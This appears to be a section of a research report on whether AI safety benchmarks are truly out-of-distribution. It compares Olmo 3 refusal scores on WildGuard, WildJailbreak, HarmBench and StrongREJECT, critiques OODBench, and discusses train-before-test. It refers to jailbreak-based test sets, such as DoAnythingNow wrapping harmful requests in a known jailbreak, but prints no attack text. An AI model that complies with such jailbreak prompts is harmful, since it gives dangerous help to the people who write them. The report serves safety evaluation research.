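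Tülu 3's developers removed training data that overlapped with their safety tests, cutting 0.7% of WildJailbreak, 1.1% of WildGuardMix and 5.4% of the GPT-4 conversations in WildChat. The largest cut was to ordinary chat data, so searching only files labelled as safety data would have missed most of the overlap.

Olmo 3's developers used a similar filter. It flags a test item if at least half of the item's runs of eight consecutive words or word fragments also appear in one training example. Some of the safety tests also share material with each other. DoAnythingNow, for example, wraps harmful requests adapted from HarmBench in a well-known jailbreak, so it would be a poor OOD test for anyone using HarmBench as the baseline.

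### Same-source tests and HarmBench compared

Two of Olmo 3's safety tests, WildGuard-Test and WildJailbreak-Test, come from the same projects as its two largest safety datasets. They are the closest published substitute for held-out prompts, but they are not a random sample of the training data, which include direct requests as well as adversarial prompts. The version of WildGuard-Test used for Olmo 3 has 749 adversarial prompts, and WildJailbreak-Test has 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones.

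The developers held out four benchmarks for the OOD test while they built the models. Three are unsuitable. Nearly every model scores close to 100% on Toxigen, a test of toxic text about demographic groups. WMDP measures knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks, and BBQ measures social bias. The fourth is StrongREJECT, here a sample of 2,294 prompts, most of which use one of 37 jailbreak techniques.

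The table gives scores in per cent for the five final Olmo models. The WildJailbreak column covers harmful prompts only. Each gap is the baseline score minus the StrongREJECT score, in percentage points.

| Model | WildGuard | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | Gap, WildGuard | Gap, WildJailbreak | Gap, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 93.8 | 39.0 | 75.4 | 79.0 | 14.8 | −40.0 | −3.6 |
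| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 99.6 | 69.1 | 94.9 | 88.1 | 11.5 | −19.0 | 6.8 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 89.4 | 25.6 | 73.5 | 80.8 | 8.6 | −55.2 | −7.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 96.9 | 71.7 | 89.7 | 90.5 | 6.4 | −18.8 | −0.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 97.8 | 60.5 | 96.0 | 91.7 | 6.1 | −31.2 | 4.3 |

Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B has the smallest gap when WildGuard-Test is the baseline, and Olmo 3 Think 32B has the smallest when HarmBench is. Tau between the two rankings is −0.2. This disagreement is not clear evidence against HarmBench, because the two same-source baselines, WildGuard-Test and WildJailbreak-Test, disagree just as much with each other (tau = −0.2), while HarmBench and WildJailbreak-Test agree fairly well (tau = 0.6).

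A random held-out sample would contain about equal numbers of prompts from both sources, so the average of the two same-source scores is a rough estimate of the in-distribution score. Ranking the models by this average agrees well with HarmBench's ranking (tau = 0.8). HarmBench scores differ from the estimate by between 5.4 points (Olmo 3.1 Think 32B) and 16.9 points (Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B). On this evidence, HarmBench orders most pairs of Olmo models correctly but gets the size of the gaps wrong, and errors this uneven could easily reverse the order of other pairs.

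The evidence is weak because it comes from only five related models and the tests are scored differently. For WildGuard-Test and HarmBench, a classifier labeled each answer safe or unsafe. For WildJailbreak-Test, it labeled each answer a refusal or not, so a safe answer that was not a refusal counted as a failure. StrongREJECT has its own classifier, which rates answers on a five-point scale.

The same results show the effect of using one developer's data as the baseline for another's model. Gemma 3 27B scores 88.4% on WildGuard-Test and 84.6% on StrongREJECT, a gap of 3.8 points. Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B is safer on both tests but has a larger gap, 6.1 points. As with the image classifiers, part of the difference may arise because Olmo was trained on prompts from the same source as the baseline. Google could also have trained Gemma on WildGuardMix, which is public.

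### Low safe rates on familiar prompts

The WildJailbreak scores are surprisingly low for models that trained on tens of thousands of WildJailbreak prompts. For Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B, the refusal rate on the harmful prompts was 83.5% after SFT, 51.5% after preference training and 60.5% after reinforcement learning. The rate fell after preference training even though the preference data included another 12,431 WildJailbreak prompts.

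The way the developers built the preference pairs may explain the drop. For many pairs, they took the preferred answer from a large Qwen model and the rejected answer from a small one, without checking which was safer. This teaches the model to answer like a more capable model, which may or may not involve refusing. Over-refusal also fell at this stage, as the model went from answering 86.9% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts to answering 99.6%. Even if outsiders obtained a closed developer's safety prompts, they would not know which answers the developer had rewarded.

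Later training can also raise the safe rate. The developers made Olmo 3.1 Think 32B by continuing the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3 Think 32B from 750 steps to 2,300 on the same data, without adding new safety data. The refusal rate on harmful WildJailbreak prompts rose from 25.6% to 71.7%, and the HarmBench score rose from 73.5% to 89.7%. The gap fell from 8.6 points to 6.4 with the WildGuard baseline and rose from −7.3 to −0.8 with HarmBench.

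Published data let researchers test such explanations by changing the data and retraining. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) does part of this. Its training mix combines new safety data with general instructions from Olmo 3's published data, excluding everything derived from WildGuardMix and every answer that opens with a refusal. A similar experiment could remove one safety dataset at a time and measure how much the score falls on prompts from that source.

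### OODBench and the argument from open models to closed ones

Another approach is to show that a test is OOD for open models and argue that it must be OOD for closed ones too. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *OODBench* for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a picture contains a given object. They call an item OOD if the object is incidental to the scene or has an unusual form. To find such items automatically, they used two image-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to flag objects that the models matched poorly with the picture. The hard set contains only items that both models flagged. GPT-4o's accuracy falls from 92.0% on ordinary items to 65.1% on this set, and Gemini's from 91.1% to 63.5%.

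The argument has three premises. The first is that the items overlap little with the training data of open models. Lin and colleagues surveyed 93 models and kept 50 that disclose their training data in enough detail and trained on COCO, a public image collection. They then selected OOD pairs of image and object from COCO's training images. For each pair, they checked whether any text about that image in a model's training data mentioned the object. The overlap rate is

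r = pairs whose object the text mentions / all OOD pairs

A model passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for r is at most 5%. Of the 50 models, 49 passed. If the models were a random sample, the true share of models that pass would be at least 89.4% with 95% confidence, which the paper rounds to 90%. With a stricter limit of 2%, 27 models passed and the lower bound drops to 39.3%.

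The second premise links these pairs to the benchmark, which uses COCO's validation images instead. A statistical test found the two sets about as similar as random halves of one set, so this premise is well supported, at least for the COCO part of the benchmark.

The third premise is that GPT-4o and Gemini both do significantly worse on the OOD items than on ordinary ones, with drops close to the average for two open models, InternVL2-8B and InternVL2.5-8B. Lin and colleagues conclude that closed models treat the items as OOD in the same way as open models.

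### Weaknesses in the argument

The 50 models are not a random sample. They belong to 14 families, and four InternVL groups account for 19 of the models. Models in one family often share training data, so counting each model separately overstates the evidence. If each family counted once and all 14 passed, the lower bound would be about 77%. If one failed, it would be about 66%.

A more serious limitation is that Lin and colleagues excluded every model with in-house training data, because they could not have measured that data's overlap. Private data are what distinguish a closed model from the 50 they examined. The confidence bound therefore describes only models with disclosed data, and examining more of them would not extend it to GPT-4o.

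Low overlap is also weak evidence that a test is OOD, because a random held-out half of a dataset can share no items with the training half and still be in-distribution. Lin and colleagues' measure is somewhat better than a search for copies, because it checks whether the training data included information about an object in a picture the model was trained on. But a model can learn to recognise a half-hidden bicycle from other pictures, which the overlap rate would not include.

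Out-of-distribution (OOD) items often lower accuracy, but so do difficult items from familiar data. The behavioural premise is therefore flawed, because a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that items are OOD. On COCO, LLaVA-NeXT-8B lost 15.5 points on the OOD items and 33.2 on difficult items that Lin and colleagues classify as in-distribution. Gemini lost 25.1 points on the OOD items and 6.0 on the difficult ones.

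Lin and colleagues reply that difficult items affect models very unevenly, whereas all models do worse on the OOD items by more similar amounts. The difference in variance is statistically significant (p = 0.023), and few items belong to both sets. This is good evidence that the two sets differ, but the selection method could explain the difference in variance. The difficult items were selected using one object detector, while the OOD items had to be poorly matched by two image-text models. Items that both models match poorly may be hard for most models.

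The comparison with InternVL is also lenient. Lin and colleagues set the permitted difference equal to the spread among the open models' drops, about 7 points for accuracy, so a closed model more easily counts as similar to the reference models when their drops differ more. On COCO, one reference model lost 27.7 points and the other 17.3.

### The same argument for safety data

The argument would be even weaker for safety data. COCO is commonly used to train vision-language models, so open models provide at least some evidence of what a closed one may have seen. Safety training has no equivalent shared dataset, because companies write many of their own prompts to fit their own policies. A benchmark could be absent from every public safety dataset and still closely resemble prompts that a company's contractors wrote.

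Open language models also provide fewer independent cases than there are models. Tülu 3 and every Olmo 3 model draw on the same three safety datasets, so finding no overlap with any of these models' training data would count as roughly one observation. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes an earlier fully open family from the same institute, but including that family would add little variety.

A closed model's behaviour cannot establish whether a prompt resembles its training data. The model may refuse an unfamiliar request because it is blatantly harmful, or comply with a familiar one because later training made refusals less likely. Safe rates on SSP-Bench's new prompts varied too widely for any typical drop to identify a prompt set as OOD. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) tests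 directly for memorised text. Such a test can suggest that a closed model has seen a particular passage, but not that its training data contained similar ones.

### Giving every model the same training

An evaluator can train all the models on the same data before testing, instead of finding out what each was trained on. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) did this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They were concerned that newer models may score well on a benchmark because their developers trained them on similar tasks, even without using the test questions.

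"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared more than 50 open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and the GSM8K mathematics problems. At the same level of training compute, models from after November 2023 clearly outperformed older ones. This advantage largely disappeared after every model was fine-tuned on the same task data. Much of the original ranking had reflected how well each model was prepared for the task.

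Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Model rankings were much more consistent across benchmarks after the common training than before. Two researchers worked on both papers, so this is not an independent confirmation, and neither paper measures refusals.

For safety, the common data could be a set of harmful prompts with suitable answers. Prompts held out from that set would be a shared ID test, because every model would have trained on data from the same source. Training on the set would not erase the models' earlier training, so the held-out prompts might still resemble one model's training data more than another's.

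The method is easiest to apply to base models, which have had no safety training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar approach, using Olmo 3's published recipe of 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs without the reinforcement learning. Anyone who trained several base models this way would know the safety data for all of them.

*How I Aligned Your Model* uses the same safety data to fine-tune models from different starting points. In the preference stage, each model writes several answers to every prompt, and a judge labels them to build the training pairs, so models that answer differently train on different pairs even when the prompts are the same. The training mix also includes general instructions. Without them, nearly all the short task requests would be paired with refusals, and a model could learn to refuse short requests in general.

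Closed models are much harder to equalise. An outsider cannot download their weights and can fine-tune them only if the provider allows it. The provider may not offer fine-tuning for its newest model, may reject harmful training prompts, and may keep filters that affect the results. Fine-tuning services also differ between companies, so the same file of examples could change two models by different amounts.

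Even where an evaluator can fine-tune the models on the same data, doing so changes what they measure. Suppose two models have safe rates of 60% and 90% on an OOD test, and both reach 95% after the same safety training. The models may learn equally well from that training, but people use the versions that score 60% and 90%. If the evaluator wants to know which company's safety training generalises better, the shared fine-tuning removes part of the difference they are trying to measure.
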